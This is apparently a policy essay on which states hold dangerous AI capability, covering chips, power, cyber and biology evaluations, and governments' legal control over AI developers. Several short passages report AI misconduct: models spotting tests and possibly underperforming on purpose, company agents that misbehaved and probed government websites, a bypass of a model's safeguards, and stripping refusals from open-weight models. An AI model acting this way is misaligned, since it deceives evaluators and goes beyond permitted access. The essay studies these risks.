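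American policy has also changed, and a rule now allows exports to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. The American think tank IFP estimates that this could permit exports of up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could manufacture in a year. Actual exports could be lower, because exporters must certify that the sales will not reduce supplies for American customers. China may also not want that many. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators have told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic chips.

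China's factories still produce little computing power by comparison. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. One reason is that many of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's main foundry, are unusable. Heffernan cites a CNAS estimate that only 26 percent are usable, against 90 percent at TSMC. SMIC also lacks ASML's most advanced machines, which ASML does not ship to China.

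Even a tiny share of the world's output can be enough to cross a threshold. If one million H200s are four times China's yearly production, China makes the equivalent of about 250,000 a year. An H200 has the same computing speed as an H100, so one year's production would more than cover the 145,000 needed for Grok 4. A training run ten times as large would need about 1.45 million, more than half of all the chips China has by ChinaTalk's estimates. The controls can therefore keep China from matching the largest American runs of the next few years, but they came too late to stop it from training models the size of Grok 4.

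### Electricity

The world's AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is about 1.7 kilowatts for each of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the Grok 4 run would take about 250 megawatts, a quarter of the output of a typical nuclear reactor, and the GPT-4 run about 10 megawatts. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the Grok 4 run would need only 670 chips after three years, and they would use little more than 1 megawatt. Almost any state can supply 10 megawatts, and most industrial states could supply 250 if they gave the project priority.

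Electricity matters more in the competition between the leading states. China generated nearly two and a half times as much as the United States in 2024, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think it has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. American companies have the chips but often wait years to connect to the grid, so many now generate power from gas on site. Analysts disagree about whether the shortage of power or of chips matters more, and the answer may vary by site. Rhodium Group calls energy the core constraint on data centres outside China, while CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the whole build-out.

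China leads in electricity and the United States in chips, but a training run needs both. China's surplus of power would matter much more if it could make good chips in large numbers. Until then, it can partly compensate by linking more of its weaker chips together and paying for the extra electricity.

### Does a state that can halt supply count as capable?

Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could each slow AI development everywhere, even without training frontier models themselves. If the world's computing power is growing about 2.5-fold a year, a twelve-month halt in new supply would leave the world with 40 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had at the end of that year.

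Some of them could cut the supply of new chips faster than others. TSMC's factories and the Korean memory makers supply parts of nearly every new chip, so a halt there would affect supply within months, although Micron could replace some of the memory and TSMC has begun production in the United States. If ASML stopped selling machines, its customers could keep using the ones they have, so a shortage would take years to build up. None of the three could switch off the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that companies already had at the end of 2025. Owners typically replace such equipment after three to six years, so most of these chips could still train models long after a halt.

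Taiwan cannot cause a catastrophe by refusing to make chips, so on a strict reading it does not meet Sears's standard. If causing a catastrophe took a training run far larger than today's, it would probably require new chips from Taiwan. A run the size of Grok 4's would not, because enough chips already exist.

The ability to halt supply is closer to the older idea of power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare it with OPEC's ability to withhold oil, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could give a state influence if it can credibly threaten to take the chips offline. China has similar power over the supply of raw materials, magnets and batteries. But carrying out such a threat would also harm the state that made it. Taiwan, for example, would be halting exports from its most important industry and cutting off its most important protector.

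Suppliers should therefore count as dangerous states only if they can also build or run dangerous systems. They still belong on a list of states whose consent is needed to limit future training runs, where Taiwan would rank well above Russia.

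## Which states' models show dangerous capabilities?

Chips limit what a state's developers can train, but any harm would come from the finished model. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network, the damage is the same whether the agent's developer used 5,800 chips or 145,000.

Other inputs are less reliable guides to a state's AI capabilities than chips are. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* examines several advantages often credited to China. The country trains a great many scientists, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, so developers in both countries train largely on the same internet, despite claims that China has more data. Tests of the models themselves have repeatedly found Chinese models some months behind American ones.

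*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference in China, also defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no minimum for training compute. But testing covers only models that already exist, so chips are the better guide to what a state might train next year.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Testers choose a task that stands in for the harmful act, fix the conditions, and count how often the model succeeds. For cyberattacks, the British AI Security Institute built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four subnetworks. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps to take over the network. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

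Test conditions affect the result a good deal. A model gets further with a larger budget, better software for running commands, or testers who know how to prompt it, so a failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. Testers must also decide how to handle safeguards. Many developers train a model to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters that block them. A test with the filters on measures what an ordinary customer could get out of the model, but turning them off comes closer to measuring what the model can do. That is more useful for comparing states, because a developer can switch off its own filters.

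The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American models without their filters but with their trained refusals in place. Its results may therefore understate what a model could do for someone who had also removed the refusals.

Ten attempts are few. If a model succeeds once in ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. A low rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

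$$1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

This gives 65 percent for ten attempts and 90 percent for 22. In a real network, however, an early failure might alert the defenders.

### The leading models on one index

The most complete comparison across states comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an Intelligence Index (version 4.3 at the beginning of October 2026). *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports the score of the best model from outside the United States and China, made by the French company Mistral. The Chinese score is the one Xiaomi published for its own model.

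| State | Best model on version 4.3 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 |
| China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 46 |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 38 |
| South Korea and all others | none above Mistral's | at most 38 |

On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 5, which has nine tests covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 again led, with 58 points. The best Chinese model was now Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with 46. Moonshot had announced it as an open-weight model but had not yet released the weights. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model was 12 points on the new version and 3 on the old one, mostly because the tests changed.

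In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 by then, so the gap had grown to 18 points.

The gap is much smaller on another index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on the LiveBench tests, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. However, an October update of V4.1 Flash scored 32 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader.

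A simple model of test scores explains how both results can be right. CAISI gives each AI model an ability score $a$ and each task a difficulty score $d$, and chooses them to fit the test results as well as possible. The chance that a model solves a task is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-a)/400}}$$

CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability at 800 and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On an easy task, with a difficulty of 400, the formula gives DeepSeek a 91 percent chance of success and GPT-5.5 a 99 percent chance. On a task with a difficulty of 1,260, DeepSeek has a 7 percent chance and GPT-5.5 a 50 percent chance. Two models will therefore score nearly the same on an index of easy tasks even if one is much better at hard ones. In CAISI's tests, both models solved 96 percent of the problems from a school mathematics competition, but GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of a set of difficult hacking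 challenges and DeepSeek an estimated 32 percent.

### The lag in months

Models can be compared by how long ago the leading models had the same ability, rather than by points. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, and Claude Opus 5.5.

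Government testers have reached similar figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyberattacks.

| Chinese model | What the testers compared | Tester | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | CAISI | about 8 months |
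| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | CAISI | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Overall ability | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | CAISI | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber ability | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |

No comparable figure for the lag is available for France or South Korea. France is probably further behind than China, since Mistral's new model scored below models from four Chinese developers in early October.

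Published estimates of a lag also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The model had not changed, but American companies had released better ones.

A six-month lead, like a lead in chips, matters less for a threat to humanity than for a contest between two states. If in January American models reach a level of ability that is enough for a catastrophe, a state six months behind reaches it in July, and both states then have the means to cause one.

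### Why an overall score is a poor guide to danger

None of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index involves attacking a network or helping to make a weapon. One checks whether a model can work with the contents of PDF documents, and another partly rewards it for saying that it doesn't know an answer. A model that does well on these tests is more likely to be good at dangerous tasks too, because both draw on reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks. But the relation is loose. Kimi K3.1 Pro beats every American model on one of the coding tests, but it scores 34 percent on a test of scientific research tasks, where GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model, scores 63 percent. Mistral Large 4 is well behind on the index, but its best result is on a cyber test.

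The score also depends on how long a model works on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at minimum effort. That 23-point difference is larger than any between the American and Chinese leaders in these rankings. Maximum effort costs ten times as much per task as minimum effort, so how dangerous a model is may depend partly on its user's budget.

### Cyberattacks

Testing is most advanced for cyberattacks, because testers can safely simulate a network and clearly tell whether an attack has worked. UK AISI uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks on skills such as finding software flaws or breaking encryption. A data analyst could manage the easiest, while the hardest take an expert with ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as the best American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well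 as one released five months earlier.

On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 was further behind, getting about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models for cyberattacks even when it came out. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. Most open-weight models from 2025 had been six to ten months behind, so the gap had narrowed. UK AISI warns against applying the estimate to other kinds of ability.

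After Kimi K3 came out in July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together.

| Model | State | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best American models | United States | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 11 | 0 |

Kimi K3 completed one attack, so it can take over a small, badly defended network by itself if someone gives it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that any of the models could take over a well-defended network.

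The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, GLM-5.2 24 percent and the leading American models an average of 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any program on the victim's computer. The best American models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none.

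All these figures for American models come from tests with the filters off, so the table compares what developers in the two countries have built. The public versions of the American models have filters on, whereas anyone who runs Kimi K3 on their own computers can run it without any. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

OpenAI's own decisions also suggest that its models have dangerous capabilities. The company calls its two most serious risk levels "High" and "Critical". In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyberattacks as a precaution, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. It limits a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops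 AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make one. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now do better than experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. But these are written tests, and making a pathogen also takes practical skill.

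The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial published in 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups then attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic code. About 5 percent of the people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those without it, a difference of one person.

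The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The trial's best estimate is that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range runs from a clear disadvantage to more than a doubling. The trial is therefore good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 or about attackers who already have some training.

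Anthropic has drawn a similar distinction between kinds of attacker. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), its report on the model's safety tests, it judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Both are Anthropic's judgements about its own product. OpenAI had started treating a model as High for biology in July 2025, again as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help a beginner. When a developer treats a model as having crossed such a threshold, it may have found a danger or may only have been unable to rule one out.

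There is little to compare these decisions with in other states. CAISI put sensitive biological questions to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models. But the test measured willingness to help, not ability, because it did not check whether the answers were correct. On FrontierScience, a set of difficult physics, chemistry and biology questions, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent, each with a margin of error of about three points. So the gap between the two countries seems to be much smaller for scientific knowledge than for cyberattacks. If that is also true of knowledge about pathogens, the overall lag in months overstates how far behind China is in the domain where a single misuse could kill the most people.

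### Automating AI research

An AI system that can do AI research could help its developer build a better one, which could then do more of the research. This might quickly widen the gap between states and leave people with less understanding of the systems they are building. The most striking figures on this come from AI companies themselves.

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Earlier that month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to research. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that people had to step in during more than half of the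 four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Independent checks have been less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The technology writer Ramez Naam found in September that OpenAI's scores on real research tasks had stayed flat. The study's two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models. Still, engineering is evidently easier for these systems than producing research that an expert accepts.

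Anthropic and OpenAI measure different things, so their figures can't be compared with each other or with a Chinese company's. Coding tests are a rough substitute, since much AI research is programming. PortBench is a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent on it, DeepSeek V4 Pro 44 percent and GLM-5.2 42 percent. By this measure, the Chinese models are far behind in a skill necessary for AI research, though the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a good research question.

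### Who runs the tests

The American government pays for CAISI's evaluations and the British government for UK AISI's. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own servers, so the developers could not influence the results. It has evaluated Chinese models regularly. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking was the best-scoring Chinese model in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the best half a year later. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 followed in the summer. Three companies have held the lead within nine months, so testing one company's model is a poor way to measure the whole country's capabilities.

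CAISI's department also administers the export controls on chips, and a finding that China is behind could help to justify them. DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, not eight. There are good reasons to trust CAISI more. It chose its tests before it knew the results, while DeepSeek chose which tests to report. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. And it doesn't always play down Chinese progress. It put GLM-5.2 only four months behind on cyberattacks, and UK AISI agreed.

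Chinese institutions also test for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government backing, published extensive test results for Chinese and foreign models. It used a framework written with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that describes itself as free of government funding. None of the models crossed the "red lines" for unacceptable risk. For biology and chemistry, however, the laboratory could not rule out that most of them had crossed the lower "yellow line", which serves as an early warning. Anthropic and OpenAI give much the same reason for their precautions. Concordia AI has since started its own platform to monitor the risks of models from China, the United States and Europe.

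The World Internet Conference report compiles results published by others, including Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, and adds no new tests. Its writers come from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself. It says the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe are not understood well enough, and calls for governments to coordinate their evaluations so that the results are comparable. If CAISI and a Chinese institute evaluated the same models under the same conditions, the results would do a lot to settle whether either is biased.

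### When openness looks like danger

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performs about as well on UK AISI's short tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as High for cyberattacks. Z.ai made no such announcement and published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyberattacks or safeguards. Counting only the models whose developers have declared them dangerous would put the United States far ahead of every other state, but it would leave out GLM-5.2.

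A comparison based on declarations would therefore penalise the companies that look for dangers and report them. It would also give governments a reason to want their companies to stay quiet. Independent tests largely avoid this problem, but only for open-weight models. If a company keeps its weights private and refuses to cooperate, testers can assess only what it offers to customers.

### When a score is too high or too low

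A model may have seen a public test, or something very like it, during training. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scores 75 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 79. On the private PortBench, they score 42 and 60. The two tests require different skills, which may partly explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but one would also expect a wider gap if Z.ai had prepared its model for the well-known public test. Artificial Analysis now bases 60 percent of its index on private questions or answers.

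Distillation from stronger models makes the gap harder to interpret. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi considers the model somewhat distilled, probably better on tests than in practical use, and most likely about six months behind.

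If he is right, Kimi K3's scores make Moonshot look closer to the frontier than it would be working alone. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies manage to block the copying. The copying matters less for the danger today than for that forecast, since a copied ability does as much harm as an original one.

Distillation may also leave a model with unusual weaknesses. A developer can copy only the abilities that the stronger model shows in its outputs, and the filters on American models block much of the work on cyberattacks. This may partly explain why Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on ExploitBench, though nobody has shown that it does.

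Models can also recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said so during safety tests. A simulated network with no defenders is fairly easy to recognise as a test. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, and it could in principle do badly on purpose. That would only lower its score, so a completed attack is still good evidence of ability, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the model is incapable. There is no evidence that this affects one country's models more than another's.

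### Models that nobody outside can test

The tables leave out unreleased models. A company usually works with a new model for weeks or months before releasing it, so the most capable models are ahead of the public ones by an unknown amount. The lag between two states could be larger or smaller than it appears, depending on which state holds back its models for longer.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh exclude military AI from their report, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI has published a test of a military's own model. A state with little computing power could still have a military model that is more capable than any public score suggests. Its cyber forces could download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and train it further on records of their own past operations. That takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model, and outsiders would know only the original model's scores.

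## Does a company's AI count as its state's capability?

Frontier AI models belong to companies, though calling Claude an American model and Kimi a Chinese one assumes that they belong to countries. By contrast, a government owns its nuclear warheads, its soldiers guard them, and a single chain of command decides whether to use them. A company such as Anthropic has foreign investors and employees, chips from Taiwan, and customers on every continent. A government may be unable to use the best model made on its own territory while officials in another country use it every day.

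### Four rules and one Google model

One can assign a model to the state where its developer is based, the home state of the parent company, the state where the data centre is located, or the state whose government can order or stop the work. The choice of rule affects which state is credited with Gemini Ultra, which Google DeepMind announced in December 2023.

DeepMind began in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with the Californian research group Google Brain in 2023. The combined laboratory still has its headquarters in London, so Gemini Ultra is British if a model is assigned to the country where its developer is headquartered. But many of the people who built the model work in California, and a company can move its headquarters without moving its chips.

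Most rankings go by the parent company, Alphabet, and count Google's models as American. If they counted them as British, the best model from outside the United States and China would probably come from London, not from Mistral in Paris.

Google's technical report on Gemini says that the company trained the Ultra model on its own chips in several data centres, but doesn't name them. Most of Google's computing capacity is in the United States, so the training most likely took place there. Once a model is trained, Google can run copies wherever it has suitable machines, so the same model can be in several states at once.

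The American government can give Alphabet orders, but the British government has less power over the company. Britain's National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block or undo takeovers of AI companies, but it doesn't cover takeovers completed before November 2020, such as Google's much earlier purchase of DeepMind. Ministers could probably disrupt DeepMind's work in London, but it is hard to see how they could make Alphabet hand over a model.

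| Rule | Whose model is Gemini Ultra? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's seat | United Kingdom | Staff, money and chips may be elsewhere |
| Parent company | United States | Ownership does not give the government control |
| Data centre | Probably the United States for training, several states for use | Companies rarely publish the locations |
| Power to command or stop | Mainly the United States | Depends on laws that governments have hardly tested |

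Which rule to use depends on the danger. For war, the government that can order a model's use matters most. Loss of control can begin wherever someone runs the model, as when a British agency's tests of American models went wrong. An agreement to limit training needs the governments that can stop that training. Stopping work is easier than commanding it, since police can close a data centre but can't make its engineers design a weapon.

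### What Washington can do to a developer

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

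The government was reacting to what Anthropic considered a minor method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. An order to Google with the same wording would have locked DeepMind's British researchers out of a model they had helped build.

The government did not publish its legal basis. Both Rozenshtein and Just Security, a legal journal, think it most likely used export-control law, under which Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence. It had often done this for chip exports to China. But it is unclear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting:

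- The model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, fit the law best. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mostly affect foreign employees.
- Some dangerous outputs might count as controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog objects that the letter named the models themselves and did not mention individual outputs.
- Access to a running model is the broadest reading and the weakest in law, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet.

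Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day, which matters more for whether its AI counts as a US capability. Washington can evidently stop people from using an American model, at least for a while, whatever the courts eventually decide.

The US government had less success when it tried to command Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's fear that the military could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Anthropic would not give way, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September, although a judge in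 California had found against the Pentagon in a parallel case. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to prevent some national-security uses. The American military was therefore removing Claude from its systems while rankings counted it as an American strength.

Through procurement, a government can only reward a company or take its business elsewhere. The Defense Production Act, an emergency law from 1950, lets the president require companies to put defence orders first. In 2023 a Biden executive order invoked the act to make developers report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Whether the act could force a developer to retrain a model is an open legal question.

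Washington also makes requests of AI developers. An executive order of June 2026 set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, and Newsday (2026) reports that developers take part voluntarily. That month, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers." It is hard to call OpenAI's compliance entirely voluntary when a competitor had just had its best models shut down. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that the vetting framework was still confidential, which makes it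 hard for outsiders to judge how much control the government has.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, so the accord covers DeepMind through its American parent. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, although Amazon and Microsoft own data centres that other developers depend on.

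Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess both, and have an independent board committee oversee everything. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. For now, Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method.

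CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date.

The accord gives the US government no new power to command or stop a developer. Under it, the highest authority over a model is a committee of the company's own directors. Legal pressure may come from outside the accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, is investigating several AI companies, and a new interagency Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

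### Beijing and Brussels

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply only when a company offers a model to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A company that trains a very capable model and uses it only internally does not have to register it.

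The Communist Party has other means of influence. Chinese law requires companies to accommodate party organisations and cooperate with intelligence work. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and a seat on its board. An American company can fight the Pentagon in court and sometimes win, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same with the People's Liberation Army. It therefore makes more sense to count a Chinese company's model as its government's capability, although Beijing can't direct the use of a capability it doesn't know about.

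The European Union has power over models that it neither develops nor hosts. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models against anyone who offers one in the EU. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or 15 million euros if that is more. Alphabet's revenue was about $350 billion in 2024, so its maximum fine would be roughly $10.5 billion.

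The European Commission can make a dangerous AI project less profitable, which may be enough to change a company's plans, but it can't shut the project down. If Gemini were withdrawn from Europe, Google could still train and run it in Iowa, and the EU's AI Act does not cover military or national-security uses.

### Who stopped the training in 2026?

Several developers held back models or stopped some of their work in 2026. The table separates training models from using them because American officials intervened only in their use.

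| When | What stopped | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| June | All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by customers | The Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic extended it to everyone |
| June | The full public launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| August | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error | OpenAI |
| August | Anthropic's riskier training environments, for several weeks | Anthropic |
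| September | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI |

The companies announced the three training pauses as their own decisions, after their agents had misbehaved. Officials may still have influenced them. By September, OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, and its managers could reasonably have expected a government order if they did nothing. Nobody outside the company can say how much that expectation affected its decision.

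Whoever decides on a pause can usually also end it. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident of its additional safeguards, and did not make this depend on a government's permission. If Washington promised Beijing a pause, it would need either new legal powers or the companies' consent. The fourth rule fits the United States less well than the June order suggests, because Washington has shown that it can shut off a finished model but not yet that it can halt a training run.

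### Private money and military budgets

In *AI and International Security*, which OpenAI published in February 2026, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues consider it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. American private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies spent several times that on infrastructure in 2025. The US Defense Department's 2025 budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion.

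The paper calls this a rough estimate, because companies rarely separate the cost of developing AI from the cost of serving customers. Serving customers is not military research, but the claim holds even if much of the spending is excluded. In 2016 the United States spent $78.1 billion on defence research, more than seven times as much as all other members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) combined, so the others spent less than about $11.2 billion between them. An eighth of the $100 billion would still be more than that. However, military budgets have risen since 2016, and the calculation leaves out China and Russia, which are not OECD members.

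All four writers worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in the conclusion. If private laboratories matter as much as defence ministries, governments have reason to buy from them, consult them and help them build data centres. The paper also recommends closer collaboration between governments and AI companies. OpenAI's interest is a reason to be careful with the paper's inference from spending to power, but not to reject its figures, most of which come from other sources.

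In *AI and International Security*, a commentary on the paper, Laird (2026) infers that governments will gain access to these capabilities without controlling the timeline, priorities or basic characteristics of the systems. But four months later, the order to Anthropic showed that a government can interrupt the timeline. The dispute with the Pentagon supports his inference about priorities.

Pruet and colleagues also propose a measure that would help with attribution. "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and the moment when that capacity is available. Suppose, with invented figures, that companies in State A own a million H100-equivalents, but the government needs 180 days to get the use of 200,000. State B has only 300,000 in total, but its government can have 200,000 working in 20 days. By day 180, B's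 government has had

$$200{,}000 \times (180 - 20) = 32 \text{ million chip-days}$$

and A's government has had none. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 14.5 million, so B could have completed two of them before A began. Nobody publishes this figure for real states, and it would probably be hard to estimate without trying it.

### Downloaded, stolen and rented models

None of the four rules works for open-weight models. Moonshot AI has its seat in Beijing, but anyone who downloads one of its models has the same model that Moonshot has. Its Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with eight H100s each can run the model. Almost any state can afford that. China may be responsible for the release, but anyone with two such servers now has the capability, and no government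 can stop its use everywhere.

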